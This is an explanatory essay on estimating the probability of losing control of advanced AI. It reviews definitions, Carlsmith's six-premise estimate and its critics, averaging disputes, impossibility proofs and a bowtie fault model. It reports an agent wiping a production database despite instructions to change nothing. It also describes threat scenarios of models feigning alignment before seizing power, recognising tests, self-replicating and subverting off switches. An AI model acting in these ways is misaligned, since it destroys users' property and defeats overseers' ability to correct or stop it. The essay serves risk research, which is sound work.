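# Estimating the Risk of Losing Control of Advanced AI, and What Safety Research Budgets Can Do About It

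## What loss of control means and why it has no track record

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. More recently, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has required developers to assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks, and a 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, has included it among the incidents that developers must report.

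Published estimates of the risk from advanced AI range from well under 1% to over 90%. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from people estimating the probability of different events. There is also no track record to check the estimates against.

### From writing to acting

A person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do with it, so controlling a chatbot mostly means controlling what it writes. Developers train it to refuse some requests and filter what still gets through. An AI agent runs code, moves files, spends money and sends messages itself, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads its output. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, mentions a coding agent that wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction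 to change nothing. A filter on the agent's wording would have done little to prevent this. Control of an agent depends on what it can reach, what its operators permit it to do there, and whether they can stop it.

Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is different from control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment is enough for control, because developers keep control of a system that robustly pursues their aims. Alignment is not strictly required, because restrictions and monitoring might control a misaligned system, although researchers dispute whether any restrictions would work on a highly capable one. An estimate of the chance that alignment fails therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance that control fails.

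Alignment is also hard to observe. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international meeting of AI scientists, researchers still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have. In practice, they check whether a system behaves as intended without assessing its goals.

Many of the best-known scenarios involve superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Stix and colleagues found that some writers' definitions of loss of control require superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

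Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further in that direction. They complain that the literature rarely says what control is before it discusses losing it, and they define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account this takes four things: 

- the ability to set and reset goals;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
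- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. 

People can lose any of these because AI has disrupted something they depend on, such as the food supply, even if no AI system has gained control of anything. This definition usefully corrects the habit of treating control as all-or-nothing, but it is too broad for estimating risk. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and a forecast has to be about something that may or may not happen.

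### Sudden, gradual and deliberate

Most people picture a sudden loss of control. In a well-known version by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, summarised by Uuk and colleagues, a model in training learns enough about its own situation to produce the behaviour its trainers reward. Its developers deploy it because it appears aligned, and it later seizes power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a scenario requires that a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, that it has a propensity to use them that way, and that people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about the overall risk because they disagree about all three conditions.

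People might also lose control gradually, as companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems because competitors do so or because the systems' advice has been good. Over time, the decisions become too complex for anyone to review. Writers call this passive loss of control, as opposed to the active kind, in which a system works against oversight. Chin and colleagues review research on gradual disempowerment, which extends the idea to whole economies, cultures and states. Each could drift away from human preferences without any one system attacking people. A gradual process can still end abruptly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an "accumulative" form in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until something triggers the loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual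 emergence as more likely.

Someone may also deliberately release an agent that nobody owns or can recall. Researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 cited two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as signs that existing agents can run with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. Better alignment would not remove this danger, since such a system may be doing exactly what its maker wanted.

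These routes call for different evidence. Tests for deceptive behaviour are relevant to the sudden case but are little help in predicting how fast ministries will delegate their decisions. Estimates often leave out one or more routes. Uuk and colleagues, for example, consider only active loss of control that no human intended. A low estimate for that route would not rule out a high one for the others.

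### How bad, and for how long

Outcomes also differ, and the most systematic attempt to sort them is the playbook by Stix and colleagues, who reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. The team rated these 12 for severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the ratings to derive three degrees of loss of control.

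| Degree | What it covers | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in economic damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containment is hard and costly but possible | Above that figure and short of an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion, as an illustration only |

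The lower boundary comes from a 2011 American risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation, to $1.4 billion. They score each scenario from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion), which puts the lower boundary at 62.

The scheme gives officials a vocabulary, and its designers do not claim exact boundaries. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. This is a weakness for anyone who wants to build on the scheme, because the chart does not separate a brief disaster from a mild but irreversible condition, which is what gradual loss of control would look like. Even the least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, and none falls under Deviation, the only degree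 for which everyday examples exist.

Whether such examples count as loss of control depends on the definition. Under the EU Code of Practice, the term covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Stix and colleagues observe that the wiped database qualifies. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the database incident because the operators regained control easily. The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy on the distinction between the two. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that even a chatbot slipping past one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. Loss of control therefore happens constantly under some definitions and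 has never happened under others.

### Two kinds of probability

Insurers know roughly what share of houses will burn next year because they have counted how many burned in past years. That kind of probability is a frequency. A subjective probability is how strongly someone expects an event, expressed as a number. It isn't arbitrary, because a person's probabilities have to be consistent with each other, and if she makes many forecasts, others can check whether the things she called 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. For loss of control in the severe sense, only subjective probabilities are available, and nobody has a long run of similar forecasts to check.

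A single probability also doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, where every mixture seems equally likely. The probability of drawing red is 50% from either. If you then draw ten balls from each urn, putting the ball back each time, and all ten are red, the probability that the next is red is still 50% for the first urn but about 92% for the second, because the draws are evidence about what it contains. Philosophers and engineers call this kind of ignorance epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as evidence comes in, while uncertainty due to chance does not.

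Whether a risk estimate expresses chance or doubt matters a great deal when developers build more than one system. Suppose someone puts the risk from one advanced system at 10%, and developers build ten. If the 10% is an independent chance for each system, the probability of at least one loss of control is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it expresses doubt about whether the training method they share works at all, either all ten systems are safe or all ten are dangerous, and the probability is still 10%. People who publish estimates seldom say which they mean.

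Some researchers decline to give a number. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They say this label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They also decline to combine the eight grades into one, because there is no validated model of how the properties interact.

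### What a number has to fix

A stated probability means little unless the speaker specifies the event, the deadline, how capable AI systems are by then, what safeguards are in place, and whether the figure is conditional on someone building the system.

A hypothetical forecaster shows how much this matters. She thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2050, and a 50% chance that developers have much better safeguards by then than they do today. If it is built, she puts the probability of losing control at 40% with today's safeguards and 10% with the better ones. If control is lost, she thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity dies out. To simplify the arithmetic, she ignores weaker systems and assumes that any disaster follows promptly.

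| Question put to her | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is loss of control if someone builds superintelligence with today's safeguards? | stated directly | 40% |
| How likely is loss of control by 2050? | 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) | 12.5% |
| How likely is it that AI causes human extinction by 2050? | 0.125 × 0.2 | 2.5% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, but the largest figure is 16 times the smallest. A journalist could report any of them as her "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Two people who give the same figure may also mean different disasters in different decades. For example, if she gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and kept the same odds on safeguards, her probability of loss of control by 2035 would be 0.1 × 0.25, which is again 2.5%.

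Real statements often leave most of the five unspecified. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a five percent probability of the worst case should compel governments to treat loss of control as a security priority. That may well be right about priorities, but the five percent figure has no deadline or assumed level of capability, so nobody could say whether the probability is that high.

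### Why the risk resists measurement

Specifying the five terms makes an estimate clear, but it doesn't make it accurate. Risk estimates usually start from a base rate, which is how often the event has occurred among comparable past cases. Strict loss of control has never occurred, and it is unclear what would count as a comparable case. Stix and colleagues found that other industries use the same phrase for aircraft that leave their flight path, cars that swerve and missing radioactive sources. People can count these events, but none involves a machine that might act to keep control from being regained. The lack of past cases doesn't prove much either, because a dangerous situation can look the same as a safe one from outside. Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "suspended" condition in which everything needed for a disaster is in place but the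 trigger hasn't occurred.

Engineers without accident data can still test components, and testing one valve helps them predict how others from the same production line will perform. But AI developers replace their product every few months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that they cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model. Research also lags behind, as Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 but stopped searching for studies in August 2025. They found that none of the studies gave strong grounds for applying its results to real deployment. This may never improve for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can spread across the internet would mean letting it try. Some models also now show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise they are being tested, which can change how they behave.

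The chance that several safeguards all fail depends heavily on whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine add nothing. The truth presumably lies between these extremes, but even a small chance of a shared failure greatly raises the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten at once. The joint risk is then about 1%, a hundred million times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from that shared condition, whose probability can't be found by testing any single safeguard.

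Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. For example, if safety measures reduce performance, a developer under commercial pressure may skimp on all the techniques at once. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and it identifies where failures could be correlated but doesn't measure how strongly.

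Forecasts of this risk can also change it. Suppose that a respected group announces a 30% chance of catastrophe within ten years, governments impose strict limits, and nothing happens. Critics will call the warning a false alarm, while the group will say that it worked. Nobody can settle the argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Forecasters who want to prompt action have to specify whether their estimate already assumes that action, and this is the hardest part of the "safeguards" condition to define.

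Finally, if AI causes human extinction, no one will be left to check the forecasts. People can only check them while extinction hasn't happened, so low estimates will look well calibrated whatever the true risk was. Bounded loss of control does not have this problem, which is a good reason to ask forecasters about it separately. Gradual loss of control has a milder version of the problem, because people would survive but might never agree on when it happened.

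### The view from Singapore

Two meetings in Singapore, a year apart, produced something close to a collective judgement on the state of this work. The first, in April 2025, brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* reported that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, with some considering it implausible within the next several years and others considering it likely. As an example of concern, it cited the open statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement gives no probability or date.

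The participants said that current measurement methods generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that tests often failed to capture the abstract properties they were meant to measure, such as deception or a tendency to seek power. They thought methods from the insurance industry suit harms that are easily expressed in money but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. Their most concrete proposal was to try to quantify the probability that each of the most promising control strategies would succeed, and they pointed to work at MIT on arrangements in which less capable systems oversee more capable ones.

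This change of question is shrewd because experimenters can already use existing systems to study whether a particular safeguard works under stated conditions. The answers would still have to be combined, which brings back the problem of shared failures, because ten separately measured success rates do not give the rate at which all ten fail together.

Participants from 13 countries attended the second meeting in May 2026 and published a revised text in July. They thought assessment had become more concrete. Researchers were measuring precursors such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and specifying the model, environment, task and budget under which each appeared. The participants cautioned that these results concern component abilities, and that the systems of the time still could not bring about a full loss of control. They also raised a new concern that developers increasingly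 use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. They judged that assessing the risk of losing control was still far more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Neither year's passage on loss of control contains a probability.

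## Estimates built from a chain of arguments

When there are no past cases to count, people can still estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps, estimating how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the estimates. In probability theory, the chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B if A has happened, times the chance of C if A and B have happened.

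Each probability after the first has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. Suppose a traveller thinks her first flight has a 30% chance of being late. If it is late, she has a 50% chance of missing her connection, and if it isn't, she has a 2% chance. The chance that the flight is late and she misses the connection is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If she instead multiplied the 30% by her overall chance of missing the connection, which is about 16%, she would get 5%, a third of the right answer. Anyone who estimates AI risk by multiplying probabilities can make the same mistake at every step after the first.

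### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote as an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, makes and carries out plans, and models the world well enough to represent how power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any objective, a system with a flawed objective may try to gain power and stop people from taking it back.

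| By 2070 (each premise assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
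| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own. Someone who puts it at 95% gets a final estimate of 7.5%.

His reason for the second is that planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. He uses "incentives" to include cases where nobody wants the dangerous properties themselves. For example, if people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead.

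Carlsmith's third premise concerns whether a system would seek power in the circumstances it actually meets. He expected full alignment to be very difficult, because developers select systems for how they behave without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Preventing power-seeking in those circumstances is less demanding, and he found its difficulty much harder to judge. He thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would catch many failures unless the system was actively deceiving its testers.

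At the fourth step, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give some warning, and the people involved to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He still put the probability at 65% because some developers will be less careful than others and he was pessimistic about international coordination. The fifth step is a large jump from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the end of human control, and he thought the world might "get its act together" in between. He said he hadn't thought much about the sixth step, which is partly a judgement about value. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future on their own would give it a lower probability.

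Carlsmith states more of his terms than most forecasters do, including an event, a deadline and a level of capability. Premises 3 to 5 also include his guesses about how developers and governments will respond. The figure excludes misuse of AI by people who control it, and any disaster in which no AI system seeks power. The running products also give his implied probabilities of a trillion-dollar disaster by this route (13.5%) and of permanent disempowerment (5.4%). The trillion-dollar disaster would be at least a bounded loss of control on the scale described earlier.

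In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 56% each would be enough, but so would a very different change, treating premise 1 as certain and raising premise 3 to 52%.

### How far small changes carry

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. Changing each premise's probability by ten percentage points while holding the others fixed shows how much this matters.

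| Premise moved | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 (80%) | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3 (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4 (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6 (95%) | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| 1 to 5 together | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Changing any single premise by ten points doesn't change the answer much. The change matters most for the premises with the lowest probabilities, because the premises are multiplied together. Raising one from 40% to 50% increases the result by a quarter, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth. But someone slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every premise gets a risk estimate more than six times that of someone slightly more optimistic about every premise, and few people could say with confidence that their 40% should not have been 50%. When Carlsmith put in low and high values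 for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited outside readers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described the claims as imprecise and asked for only a loose sense of their views. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the reviewers' probabilities differed by far more than that.

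Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought 5% was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix: APS systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith had assigned these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares assigned them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

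At the other end were 21 superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting shorter-term events. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited them, as *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes, and their combined answers in 2023 were these:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
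| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, not 1%, because each figure is a median, the middle answer to one question. The person with the middle answer to one question usually isn't the person with the middle answer to the next, so multiplying a group's medians generally doesn't give the median of its members' individual products.

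The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but their overall estimate was lower because they thought people would very probably contain a misaligned system before it did irreversible harm. Soares disagrees with Carlsmith most about this same part of the argument, but in the opposite direction. His 95% for the last of the three premises is nearly five times Carlsmith's 20%, while his figure for feasibility is only about 1.3 times Carlsmith's. The estimates therefore differ mainly over whether people could still correct a dangerous system after deploying it, and much less over whether anyone will build one.

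Soares's view depends on abilities arriving suddenly. He thinks that the most dangerous feats, such as designing lethal nanomachines, need only enough high-quality thinking, and that a system which can do 90% of the design work gets far less than 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that the clear line between flying and not flying didn't produce a sudden jump in usefulness, because early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet and improved from there. Gradual improvement in dangerous abilities would give people accidents they can learn from, but the warnings that Carlsmith counted on at premise 4 may never come if those abilities arrive all at once.

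None of the reviews settles this. Carlsmith also cautions that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. That is a reason to take the superforecasters seriously, although their track records come mainly from questions that resolve much sooner.

### The objection to long chains

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. He thought the report was mostly an exercise in what the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps.

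One problem is that people who feel unsure choose numbers near the middle of the scale. Six steps at 50% give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. People may also estimate the later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened, as the traveller did. Suppose a forecaster thinks she is equally likely to live in a careless world, where each of six steps has an 80% chance, or a careful one, where each has a 20% chance. Before anything happens, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, she should suspect that her world is the careless one, so the second step becomes 68% likely, the third 76%, and the later ones nearly 80%. The chance of all six steps is therefore about 13%, eight times as high.

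A chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this, calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

He had raised most of these problems himself. He replies that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many things to happen. His example is a prediction that on New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. It would be wrong to give this a substantial probability just because long chains can mislead. He also checked his answer by rewriting the argument. The three-premise version again gave about 5%, and a version about avoiding catastrophe gave about 95%,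 though he admitted that by then he was used to the original numbers.

The positive version did not reassure Soares. Humanity escapes Carlsmith's scenario if any one of the six premises fails, so a person who gives each premise 50% will conclude that survival is almost certain. Soares suggested making survival depend on a chain of conditions instead. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse those numbers, but used them to show that whichever outcome depends on the chain will look unlikely.

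Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. For example, if survival is certain when all three hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, its total probability is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, twice the figure from the chain alone. Omitting routes to an outcome therefore distorts chains that end in survival just as it distorts chains that end in disaster. Correcting either kind requires estimating what happens when a premise fails, which few people who publish such chains do.

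The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, provides a little evidence on how large the bias is. It includes a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, who gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's and also directly estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe if someone invents human-level AI. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers to the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The products are lower, as the objection predicts, but only by a fifth to a quarter. The sample is small and self-selected, and people who answer both kinds of question in one sitting may try to make them agree. Still, a bias of that size would not take anyone from 5% to 77%, so most of the gap between Carlsmith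 and Soares comes from what they believe about AI.

### The dispute over averaging

The same essay is better known for its best estimate of 1.6%, which is less than a tenth of the result of multiplying its survey answers together. The two figures differ because the author, whose background is in health economics, accounts for uncertainty about each step. He simulates many combinations of plausible answers and looks at the whole spread of results.

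Suppose, for example, that an event needs three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. There are eight equally likely combinations of these probabilities.

- In one combination, all three steps have a 90% chance, and the event's probability is 72.9%.
- In three, one step is at 10%, and the probability is 8.1%.
- In another three, two steps are at 10%, and the probability is 0.9%.
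- In the last, all three are at 10%, and the probability is 0.1%.

The average of the eight is 12.5%, the same as 50% × 50% × 50%. But seven of the eight combinations are below the average, because one low step is enough to make the product small. This is the essay's main point, and it is correct. The author concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The dispute is about how to combine the estimates into a single number. An arithmetic mean adds the values and divides by how many there are. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the corresponding root, which gives more weight to low values. The essay uses a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of its simulated results is 9.65%, about six times the geometric mean.

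Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that it lives in a world where the risk is 1% and in one where the risk is 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.01 × 0.5, or about 7%. (The essay actually averages odds and converts the result back to a probability, which here gives about 9%.)

For a government deciding what to do, the relevant risk is 25.5%. If 200 governments were in this position, 100 in each kind of world, about one of the first hundred would suffer the catastrophe and about 50 of the second hundred, or 51 in total. If a safeguard removed the risk entirely and cost 15% of the damage from a catastrophe, all 200 governments could buy it for the equivalent of 30 catastrophes and prevent 51. A government that used the geometric mean would put the risk at only 7%, less than the safeguard's 15% cost, and wrongly turn it down.

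Geometric means of probabilities can be inconsistent. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% in one world and 50% in the other, the geometric mean is about 7%. The chances of no catastrophe are then 99% and 50%, and their geometric mean is about 70%, so the two means don't add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead fixes this, but the result still isn't the rate at which catastrophes would happen.

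There is a reasonable case for averaging odds to pool several people's forecasts of the same event. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, it doesn't follow that half of all possible worlds have each level of risk. Forecasters often default to the geometric mean of odds, though they argue about when it works. The essay's data began as the opinions of 42 people, so its choice has some basis. But the essay then treats the results as worlds we might live in, and the arithmetic mean is the right one for a bet across possible worlds.

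The author puts little weight on any average, and says that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The example supports him, because a government that could learn which world it was in before paying for the safeguard would buy it only in the dangerous one. But until the government finds out, it faces a 25.5% risk, even though half of the worlds it might be in are fairly safe.

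### What a proof of impossibility can show

Some writers have tried to reason about control using mathematical proof instead of judgement. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because no procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would be such a procedure, so it can't exist. The argument has four steps.

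1. Assume that someone has a checker which takes any program and its input and always correctly reports whether running the program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then carries out some action that harms humans.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so it harms humans exactly when T stops on I.
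4. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops, and since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so there is no such checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, and that at least one of its available actions harms humans. Blocking the system exactly when it would do harm requires the impossible checker, so perfect containment of this kind is also impossible.

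The proof is sound, but it applies only to methods that must work for every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, engineers can establish what a particular program will do, especially if they wrote it to be checked. CSER adds that developers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs.

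Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered this way around the problem. They say that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works only for restricted kinds of program, and that a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change would be too general and involve too much of the world. This is a serious practical difficulty, and CSER agrees that complex programs can have unintended consequences. But the halting problem doesn't prove that useful systems would be too hard to check.

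Later impossibility results also don't rule out verifying particular systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide in general whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. In a 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita extends the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system could be checked at one moment, though the check might take impractically long. But no general method can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change to itself. That is a good reason not to treat a safety certificate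 as permanent, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular change to a particular system.

None of these theorems implies a probability of losing control. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, a checker will have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate. That could mean one error in a trillion programs, but the theorem also allows a checker that is wrong half the time. Even a known error rate would measure only how often the checker is mistaken, not how often AI systems are dangerous. They acknowledge that smartphone apps lack the same guarantee, and that people use them every day without expecting a nuclear war.

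The impossibility result would hold whether all AI systems ever built turned out to be safe or all turned out to be dangerous, so it gives no reason to raise or lower the risk estimate for a particular system. Changing the estimate requires evidence about the system itself, such as how its developers trained it, what it can access and how it behaves.

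## Engineering models: fault trees, barriers and simulation

Engineers at nuclear plants and chemical works also have to estimate the probability of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Like Carlsmith, they break the event into steps, but their models allow several routes to the same accident rather than a single chain of premises, and give each safeguard its own failure rate.

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a tank of solvent overflows only if its inlet valve sticks open and its automatic shut-off also fails. The shut-off fails if either the level sensor or the pump switch fails. The valve sticks open in one year out of ten. When needed, the sensor fails 2% of the time and the switch 1%, so the shut-off has what engineers call a probability of failure on demand of about 3%. The chance of an overflow is then 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.3%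 a year.

An event tree works forwards from the accident to its consequences. If the wall around the tank fails to hold the spill 5% of the time, and escaped solvent catches fire 10% of the time, the chance of a fire outside the wall is 0.3% × 5% × 10%, or about one in 67,000 a year. A bowtie diagram puts the fault tree on the left, the event tree on the right and the accident, called the top event, in the middle. Safeguards on the left are called preventive barriers, and those on the right are called mitigative barriers.

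The engineer may not be sure that the sensor fails exactly 2% of the time. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a specified range, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the answers shows how much the uncertainty about the inputs matters, if the ranges are sensible. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review of practice in five industries, gives the usual warning of "garbage in, garbage out".

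Nuclear analysts trace the large-scale use of these methods to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They now work at three levels: how often the reactor core suffers damage, how likely the containment is to fail and release radiation, and what harm the release would do to the public. Their numbers come from plant records, component tests and expert judgement. Anyone who models loss of control of AI must rely almost entirely on judgement.

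### A bowtie for loss of control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint posted in June without peer review, applies all of these tools to the period up to 2070. A smaller forerunner, Gomez's *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control* (2024), was a course project that weighed dangerous capabilities against protective measures. The preprint has a full bowtie diagram, with six threats on the left.

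| Threat | Chance it arises | Barriers, and how often each fails | Chance it gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 15% | Isolation 60%, compute limits 40%, scalable alignment 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Adversarial testing 50%, international governance 55%, compute limits 40% | 2.0% |
| AI only pretends to be aligned | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, scalable alignment 45% | 2.7% |
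| AI's values become impossible to change | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, scalable alignment 45% | 1.5% |
| AI subverts its off switch | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, spare kill switches 60%, compute limits 40% | 2.2% |
| People misuse an aligned AI | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

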